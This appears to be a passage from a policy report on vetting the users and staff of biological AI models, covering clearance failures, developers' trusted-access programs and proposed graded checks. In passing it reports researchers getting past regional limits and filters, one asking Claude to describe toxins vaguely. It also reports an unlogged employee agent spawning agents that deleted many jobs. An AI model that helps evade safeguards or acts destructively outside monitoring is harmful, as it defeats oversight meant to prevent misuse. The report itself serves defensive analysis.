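Snowden is the hardest of the three for any form of vetting to catch, because he acted from political conviction and his job let him move large amounts of data without attracting attention. The NSA responded by announcing a two-person rule for its system administrators, which doesn't depend on identifying leakers in advance.

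The same company, USIS, had investigated the backgrounds of both Snowden and Alexis. In 2014 the Justice Department accused it of submitting at least 665,000 investigations to the government without properly reviewing them. This makes the failures harder to interpret, because the investigations may have been careless and so may not show how well careful vetting works. But any program that has to process millions of people will be under pressure to cut corners, so it should be judged by the investigations it actually carries out.

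Newer checks have also failed. By the end of 2021, the Defense Department had enrolled its cleared workforce in continuous monitoring of criminal, financial and other records. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a top secret clearance, for posting classified documents in an online chat group. The monitored records had contained nothing to flag him. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of his unit had known of as many as four instances of suspicious behaviour and had deliberately not reported them in full.

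Four notorious cases show that people who pass a check still need to be monitored, but they are too few, among millions of cleared people, to show that vetting is useless.

### The protective suit at Fort Detrick

In 2025, US health officials described what may have been sabotage at the Integrated Research Facility, a maximum-containment laboratory of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that studies Ebola and similar viruses. The facility is at Fort Detrick, where Ivins also worked, but he worked for a different institution.

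The most specific account comes from one anonymous health department official, who told Fox News that a researcher had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel and had since lost their job. Officials have confirmed parts of this on the record. The Blaze reported that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, attributed the incident to a contractor's "personal dispute" and said he had learned of it only weeks later. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the FBI was investigating and that a contractor may have been exposed to Ebola, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sarah Elfreth's *Elfreth Joins Maryland Delegation in Demanding Answers on Research Pause* (2025).

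The FBI's findings were still not public a year later. In a letter dated 18 March 2026, Senator Van Hollen and two other members of Congress asked what the FBI had found and whether the laboratory had changed its safety procedures (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). The letter dates the incident to 10 March 2025, seven weeks before NIH halted the research on 29 April. Deliberate damage is the most likely explanation, but no investigator has publicly confirmed who did what or why.

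If the account is right, the case is a significant failure of vetting. Ebola virus is a Tier 1 agent, so anyone at the facility with access to it should have passed both the FBI's check and a suitability assessment. The public accounts don't say whether the accused researcher had. The case would also show a weakness in measuring vetting's success by thefts, because an insider could endanger a colleague's life without removing anything from the laboratory.

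### What counts in favour of vetting

The best-documented benefit is that programs turn some people away. By 2009, the select agent program had refused 192 of 31,349 applications. The National Research Council noted that this could mean either that the check was too lenient or that institutions were already weeding out unsuitable people before they applied. Nobody could tell which was right without knowing how many dangerous people had applied.

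Some of those refusals were mistakes. Applicants appealed 58 times and won 22 times. A factual error was then the only ground for appeal, so if the 192 include the refusals that officials later reversed, at least one in nine was wrong on the facts. Even a correct refusal shows only that the applicant met a legal definition, and the government has not claimed that anyone it turned away was planning an attack.

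AI companies could easily misread low numbers of this kind. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that a developer with thorough vetting, strong deterrents and few flagged employees could cite these as evidence of safety. A low number of flags would support that claim only if the developer knew that its checks would have flagged a dangerous person. The paper acknowledges that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, because foreign agents in particular are hard to catch.

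Removals from nuclear programs are much more frequent. Few of them can have stopped an attack, but they probably prevented accidents, which may be reason enough to have a reliability program.

Deterrence could be the largest benefit of vetting, but it leaves the least evidence. The National Research Council's polygraph committee thought that polygraph screening probably did discourage some bad applicants and prompt some employees to confess, although its only evidence was field reports and indirect research. These effects depend on people believing that the polygraph works, whether or not it does. The committee warned that managers may believe this too and relax their other precautions.

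The same thing can happen with any check. The National Research Council cites a warning from the professional body for industrial psychologists that theft could increase if an employer introduces an integrity test and then removes its security cameras. Intrusive screening might also leave successful applicants resentful, and insider crimes often start with a grievance. The council's committee found no clear evidence that screening changes how people behave on the job, so this worry is plausible but unconfirmed.

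### One-time checks, continuing evaluation and peer reporting

No direct evidence shows that any of these measures prevents attacks. They differ in how much indirect evidence supports them and in how often they have failed when they were needed.

| Measure | Best evidence in its favour | Main evidence against it | Overall strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records check at entry | It reliably finds recorded legal bars | Most known insiders had no such record | Weak for attacks, good for enforcing the legal bars |
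| Integrity test | Reviews link scores to ordinary misconduct | No research links scores to serious security crimes | Moderate for misconduct, unknown for attacks |
| Polygraph screening | It may deter people and prompt confessions | Large numbers of false positives or missed spies | Good evidence that it detects poorly |
| Continuing checks of records | They find arrests and debts sooner | Teixeira had a clearance while they were running | Weak to moderate |
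| Peer reporting | People noticed signs before most known attacks | Colleagues often say nothing | Moderate that signs exist, weak that reporting stops attacks |

One-time checks are easiest to justify for excluding people with an obvious problem at low cost, but they can't detect problems that arise later. More thorough checks at entry may help a little. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks adapting enhanced government background checks for AI laboratory staff tenth for cost-effectiveness among its proposals. These checks would cover finances, foreign contacts and mental health treatment. The paper claims only that they "could help reduce insider threats".

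Continuing evaluation is clearly faster than checking only at renewal. If an arrest is equally likely at any point in the three years that an FBI approval lasts, a renewal check would discover it 18 months late on average, whereas an automatic notice could arrive within days. Earlier notice can prevent harm only if the insider does something that leaves a record. Many don't, and most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had no arrest record.

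Peer reporting has the most relevant evidence behind it, because colleagues see the behaviour that studies of insiders keep finding. Its weak point is the decision to speak up. Hasan's colleagues, Teixeira's unit and many of the people around the 63 shooters knew something but either didn't pass it on or told someone who did nothing. Better tests won't fix this, but people might be more willing to report concerns and act on them if a report had less drastic consequences for the person concerned.

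The National Research Council describes a committee run by the airline pilots' union. Its trained volunteers talk to pilots whose colleagues think that stress or a personal conflict has made them unfit to fly. The committee is independent of management, never represents the pilot to the airline, and can refer the pilot to an outside mental health expert. Airlines support it because it saves them money. Pilots presumably trust it because it is confidential and keeps no written records, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how often it works.

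## Applying these checks to the users and staff of biological AI

AI developers already vet some of the people who use their strongest biological capabilities. They mostly check the organisation that applies and let it decide which of its scientists to admit. The Select Agent Program also relies on employers, but the FBI checks each person and federal inspectors look at the employer's records.

### How OpenAI admits biologists

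OpenAI has one access program for its mainline models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models it built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of the first program. Applicants must show who they are, that they belong to the organisation they name, and that they have authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the organisation's mission. A vaccine company could ask for help with vaccines, but a software company that had never worked on viruses would need to explain its interest in them.

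Those conditions cover identity and purpose, but OpenAI relies on the customer to ensure that its staff are reliable. The customer declares on the form that it has channels for reporting misconduct, a named person responsible for insider threats who also oversees use of the program, and "baseline insider risk controls". OpenAI's examples of these controls are periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks "where appropriate". The customer decides when background checks are appropriate, so a company that has never run one could probably make the declaration in good faith.

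The customer must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. This is stricter in one respect than the select agent rules, which don't require a laboratory to tell the government when it suspends a scientist. But customers have reasons to be slow to suspect anyone. OpenAI can end their access without a refund, and most must pay for claims that outsiders bring over misuse of their accounts.

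The conditions for GPT-Rosalind are similar. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an organisation needs controls against insider misuse and a designated person responsible for safety. It may give access only to people with "a defined, approved need". The person who submits the form has to show government ID, but their colleagues apparently don't. Once OpenAI has approved the organisation, the organisation's administrators invite users by entering email addresses or uploading a list, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains. They then turn on the model for selected users. An administrator can give someone access by mistake, because a permission that is off in one of a user's roles can still be granted by another role.

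GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research gives access to stronger models, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, which is reasonable if the further review shows that a Research organisation deserves more trust. But the review mainly covers the organisation, so a dishonest scientist who works there would have a stronger model and lighter monitoring.

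At a US university without its own agreement, the head of the laboratory applies for access and then controls who gets it. Laboratory heads know their students and postdocs far better than OpenAI could. They also need those people's work, which may make them slow to exclude anyone.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has made less public, and does not seem to have published the criteria it now applies to biomedical organisations that want Mythos 5.2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2023) includes an October 2024 plan to judge partners on their overall trustworthiness and on how beneficial their project was before relaxing any safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that safe access will require information about accounts and institutions, and keeping some user data so that staff can spot misuse.

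A developer can reasonably leave the vetting of individuals to their employer, who sees them every day and can call their referees. But the developer then relies on checks that it did not make and may never have examined. In 2026, Anthropic learned from its experience with its own contractors that such checks can be weak.

### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 50,000 people had used its models without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. They worked on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test what the models produce. Between May 2025 and April 2026 they generated around 133 million exchanges, and the vast majority of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

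Outside vendors had vetted these people. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping" even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, who tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix it.

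The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the filters and also the record of anything they would have caught, so Anthropic had to go back to the stored conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the users had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises
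- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. The Next Web reports that they found a handful of conversations that could have had a harmless or harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

This is good evidence about the 62. It is weaker for the red-teamers, because their job gave them an excuse to ask for dangerous things and Anthropic thought an attacker might take that job. If the 30 came from the red-teamers' 378 transcripts and none was worrying, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been worrying, at 95 per cent confidence. Nobody seems to have read the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, although those teams could have included a malicious insider.

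Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account, Anthropic reasoned that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, and most of the contractors' conversations were short. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less sure, because someone stuck at a single step may need only one good answer. The contractors also averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so a patient contractor could have spread a project over many short conversations.

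The filters and the vetting both failed, and if either had worked, it would have limited the damage from the other's failure. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, from February. The company now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low, and thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps remain undiscovered. A developer that relies on vendors could test them fairly cheaply by sending them fictitious applicants with obvious problems and counting how many they hire.

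### The scientists Anthropic found in September

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. The scientists were in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services and had got around its regional limits. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and did not assert that anyone intended harm.

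Two of the cases involved research that could have made a virus more dangerous. In one, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, sent through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days. In the other case, a researcher at a credible institution spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models and got mainly clerical help.

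The filters did much less in the other three cases. One user drafted an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The filter let it through because the application's stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes and with state support. One of them told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports.

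These last cases persuaded Anthropic that filters alone were not enough. Someone developing a painkiller may type the same request as someone developing a poison, so a filter must either block both, which harms medical research, or allow both, which offers no protection. The company concluded that trusted access programs were "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". That argument holds even if none of the five scientists was malicious, because Anthropic could not tell their intentions from what they typed.

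The cases are good evidence that requests alone are not enough to judge intent, but weaker evidence that vetting would reveal more. At least some of these scientists had real posts and real projects, and might well have passed a check of affiliation and purpose if they had lived elsewhere. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders also can't judge how alarming the five cases were, because the company has withheld the details they would need.

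### Letting institutions vouch for their scientists

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) describe a fuller version of OpenAI's approach in *Know Your Scientist*. They borrow from banking's "know your customer" rules, which require a bank to identify its customers, turn away those on sanctions lists and investigate unusual transactions.

Under this proposal, a researcher who wants to use a biological model applies through her institution, which confirms who she is, what her job is and that the project is legitimate. The host, which runs the model, keeps a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts. It asks for more evidence of good oversight when the model is more dangerous, so an institution might qualify for a small protein model but not for one that designs whole genomes. Anyone on a government sanctions or terrorism list, or convicted under the biological weapons laws, is ineligible.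 An institution can sponsor a visitor or an independent researcher if it takes responsibility for them.

After admitting the researcher, the host compares what she does with what she said she would do. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a user who generates sequences that resemble parts of a virus. A reviewer would let her continue if she is developing a flu vaccine, but would ask questions if she had said she was studying mitochondria. The host also looks for patterns over months. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

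An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse a model could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share lists of the people they had excluded, so that those people could not switch to a competitor.

The proposal has two strengths. It penalizes careless vetting by the institution, which otherwise has little reason to care what its staff do on another company's computers. And it is easier to judge fairly whether someone's actual use matches their stated project than to judge their character.

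Its weakest assumption is that institutions already vet their scientists. Feldman and colleagues point to hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews, but most universities hire for talent, and biosafety and ethics committees mainly judge projects. A university without Tier 1 agents may have no procedure for deciding whether a scientist is reliable, so its endorsement may mean little more than that she works there. The penalties could also give a university a reason to hide a problem, so hosts would need to count a prompt report in its favour.

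The shared exclusion list needs stronger safeguards than Feldman and colleagues propose. One host's mistake could shut a scientist out of every major model, yet the proposal leaves appeals and review times to each host.

The three want hosts to adopt all this voluntarily at first. Federal research funders could later make adoption a condition of their grants. For the riskiest models, a federal agency could vet individual researchers itself. They consider this the hardest option because it would need money, staff and sustained attention.

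### Deeper checks on individuals

In *The Uncleared Lab*, the commentator aghuff would choose that harder option. aghuff complains that US policy covers experiments but not the people who do them. The FBI does check people, but only for a fixed list of about 65 known agents, so someone who designs something new with an AI model may never be checked. The July 2026 policy that replaced the one aghuff criticises doesn't require anyone to assess a researcher's character either.

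aghuff would tie vetting to what the work makes possible. It would apply to people who do research that could make a pandemic pathogen worse, who build a self-spreading agent from synthetic parts, or who build or operate the most capable biological design tools. They would undergo a deeper investigation than the FBI's, then continuous evaluation and a review of any ties to hostile states. The government would make this a condition of federal funding and of work at the highest containment level. Most biologists would never meet a security officer.

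The proposal includes protections against abuse. The government would publish the triggers. Scientists could see adverse information, rebut it and appeal. The system would expire unless Congress or the agencies renewed it, and nobody could use it to police what scientists think or say. aghuff is about 65 per cent confident in this design, and more confident that the problem is real.

Continuous evaluation is the best part of the idea, but the argument for it relies on the anthrax letters, and aghuff does not believe that Ivins sent them. That leaves the argument without a confirmed case of the kind of insider that continuous evaluation is meant to stop.

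The word "operate" also needs a limit. General models now do much of what specialised design tools do, and if everyone with an account counted as an operator, the government would have to investigate millions of people. It would be better to investigate those with permission to use a model without its biological safeguards. A rule based on capability alone would treat a schoolteacher using Fable the same as a virologist using Mythos, because both use the same underlying model.

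### Where both proposals struggle

Neither proposal would easily stop a scientist with a real post, a real project and a hidden purpose. Her institution would vouch for her, as Ivins's presumably would have done for him. Monitoring works only if her misuse looks different from her declared work, and for someone who develops vaccines against a dangerous virus it may not. Feldman and colleagues accept that no access system fully solves this. Continuous evaluation might reveal a change in her behaviour, but most of the people it flagged would be harmless. A narrower permission would probably help more than either. Permission for "this protein, for this project, until June" covers far less dangerous biology than permission for "influenza vaccines", and a reviewer could see when she strayed from it.

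State-backed institutions are a different problem because the institution itself may want the dangerous work done, in which case its endorsement is worthless. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-funded state could set up a front institution, but note that banks have learned to detect some customers who hide behind complicated ownership.

Deeper checks on individuals wouldn't help much here. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could answer every question honestly and pass. The host would learn more by asking who pays for the research, who will receive the results and which building the work will happen in. In the blocked grant application, the military location increased Anthropic's suspicion.

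Both proposals could also exclude honest foreign researchers who deserve access. Feldman and colleagues suggest signs of trustworthiness such as a biosafety committee and federally funded research under established oversight, but a good laboratory in Nairobi may have no American grant. They also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. A cautious university may refuse simply because it can't check a foreign researcher's records, and other hosts could then count that refusal against her.

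aghuff calls discrimination the gravest objection and wants investigators to look at specific ties to hostile states instead of nationality, with audits for unequal effects. That is fairer than the nationality bar in select agent law, but it still leaves investigators with records they can't obtain. Hosts could reduce the problem by accepting equivalent evidence, such as a licence from another country's biosafety regulator or a joint project with a laboratory they already trust. OpenAI offers its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind only to US universities, but OpenAI opened its biodefence program, which pays for participants' access, to qualified applicants anywhere.

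Neither proposal would cover open-weight models such as Evo 2, which anyone can download. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this about their own proposal and suggest that the government use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable biological models on hosts' own computers. This would slow the spread of new models but couldn't recall the ones people already have.

Vetting can therefore protect only the abilities that the restricted model has and the best open-weight model lacks. The blogger behind ai.rud.is thinks that GLM 5.3, a freely available model, is already as capable as Mythos 5. If that were true in biology, two months of vetting for Mythos 5 would protect very little and would push honest scientists towards a model that nobody monitors. Copying can also reduce the restricted model's lead. Anthropic found that a model trained on another model's answers can acquire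 dangerous biological abilities even when few of those answers concern biology, and the original's safeguards don't transfer.

A developer should reconsider every few months which capabilities still need strict vetting. Vetting the people who look after a model's weights is worthwhile as long as the model is ahead of freely available ones, since a thief who published the weights would immediately eliminate that lead.

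### Checks for each of the five roles

The owner of a biological model should first remove access that people don't need, as the Energy Department expects its nuclear sites to do. If a project requires answers to only one kind of sensitive question, the owner can relax safeguards for just that kind. The remaining checks should be stricter when one person could do more harm alone and when the harm would be harder to undo.

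| Role | Proportionate checks | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Confirmed identity, an automatic search of exclusion lists, and monitoring of flagged use | There are many of them, the safeguards still apply, and the owner can close an account |
| User with biological safeguards off | The same, plus the employer's endorsement, a narrow approved project and yearly renewal | Their requests may look dangerous even when honest, so the reviewer needs a stated purpose to compare them with |
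| Contractor who tests or rates outputs | A background check and references that the owner sees for itself, access limited to the assigned task, and a second reader for a sample of the work | The job is good cover for dangerous questions, and a vendor's screening may be poor |
| Engineer who can change safeguards | A suitability assessment, yearly review, peer reporting and two-person approval | One change can affect every user |
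| Custodian of the weights | The same as the engineer, plus questions about finances and outside interests, and regular work on site | The owner can't recall a copy, and outsiders may try to bribe or threaten a custodian |

The questions about finances are there because a custodian with no interest in biology could still sell a copy to pay a debt. The evidence that debts predict betrayal is mixed, so a disclosed debt should lead to a conversation and perhaps an offer of help, never to automatic refusal.

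None of the roles gets a polygraph or a routine psychological test, because neither has good enough evidence behind it for this purpose.

Logs must cover everyone, including the engineers who maintain them. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged set an agent to work on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out because of the deletion, and its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive systems.

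### A facility with 200 users and 12 staff

Suppose a public research institute runs its own biological model for scientists at several universities. Of its 200 users, 180 work with the safeguards on and 20 have approval to work without them. The 12 staff are four contract testers, five engineers who can change the safeguards, and three custodians of the weights.

Every figure in the table below is an assumption. For engineers and custodians, the costs are slightly above the $2,000 per person that some laboratories reported for Tier 1 checks, and the delays are similar to the one to a few months that US citizens waited for clearance.

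| Role | People | Cost per person | Total cost | Delay in working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | 180 | $20 | $3,600 | 2 |
| User with safeguards off | 20 | $400 | $8,000 | 10 |
| Contract tester | 4 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 15 |
| Engineer | 5 | $2,500 | $12,500 | 30 |
| Custodian | 3 | $3,500 | $10,500 | 40 |
| Total | 212 | | $38,600 | |

The facility also needs someone to run the system, read references and listen to concerns. A half-time reliability officer might cost $60,000 a year, and outside help with appeals another $5,000. That brings the first-year total to $103,600, or about $490 a person. If renewals cost a third as much as the first round of checks, later years would cost about $78,000. Most of the money pays for the officer's time, so a facility could save by sharing an officer with a neighbouring facility.

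Giving everyone the custodian's checks would cost $742,000 before salaries, about 19 times as much as the graded scheme. The total waiting time would rise from 890 working days to 8,480. If the checks wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless people, the facility would have about 11 false positives. Under the graded scheme, it would have one or two among the 32 people who get more than the basic check. The basic check would also produce a few false alarms among the 180 ordinary users, mostly people who share a name with someone on a sanctions list, but the officer could usually clear these in minutes.

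Waiting for these checks should disrupt work less than it does in a pathogen laboratory, where a new recruit needs a constant escort. A scientist whose application is pending can use the model with its safeguards on, and a new engineer can work on a test system that holds no biological model.

The number of users with safeguards off is probably the most important assumption. If 60 people needed this access instead of 20, the initial checks would cost only $15,200 more, but the officer would have three times as many projects to understand and might start approving them without reading them properly.

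Three custodians may also be too few. If each is available 80 per cent of the time and any action on the weights needs two of them, the facility can act about 90 per cent of the time. Suspending one lowers that to 64 per cent. A manager who knows that a suspension will halt work has a strong reason to overlook a concern. For about $1,000 more, the facility could vet one of the engineers to the custodian's standard as a fourth keyholder. It could then suspend one person and still act about 90 per cent of the time.

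### An appeal route for the facility

Existing programs offer users little help in contesting a decision. An applicant OpenAI rejects for GPT-Rosalind can follow the instructions in the decision notice or write to customer support. A scientist whose administrator leaves her off the list would presumably have to raise the matter with her employer.

The facility could do better without much expense. These time limits are also assumptions:

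1. Within 5 working days of refusing or suspending someone, the reliability officer gives them the reasons in writing. If the full reasons would expose someone who made a report, the officer gives a summary.
2. The person has 20 working days to reply, correct errors and name people who can support their account.
3. A panel of three decides within another 15 working days. One member comes from outside the facility, and none took part in the original decision.

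The whole process takes at most 40 working days. In the meantime, a user keeps an account with the safeguards on, unless there is evidence of misuse, and a suspended employee does other work on full pay. For the 180 ordinary users, who risk losing only an account, a second member of staff could instead review the decision within a week.

The panel should apply different standards to different roles. For a custodian, it could reasonably rule against the person when serious doubts remain, because a stolen copy can't be recovered. For a user, the facility should have to cite something specific, such as a false statement or work outside the approved project. For both, the panel should consider what has changed since the decision, including treatment or a repaid debt, which a judge in the Energy Department's program may not do.

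Some refusals will come from a user's university rather than the facility. The panel can't order a university to vouch for anyone, but it can let the user find another sponsor and decline to treat the first refusal as evidence against her. If the panel overturns one of the facility's own decisions, the officer should correct the record and inform anyone who received it. The facility should not put a user's name on a list it shares with other hosts until the appeal is over, unless it has evidence that she tried to misuse the model.
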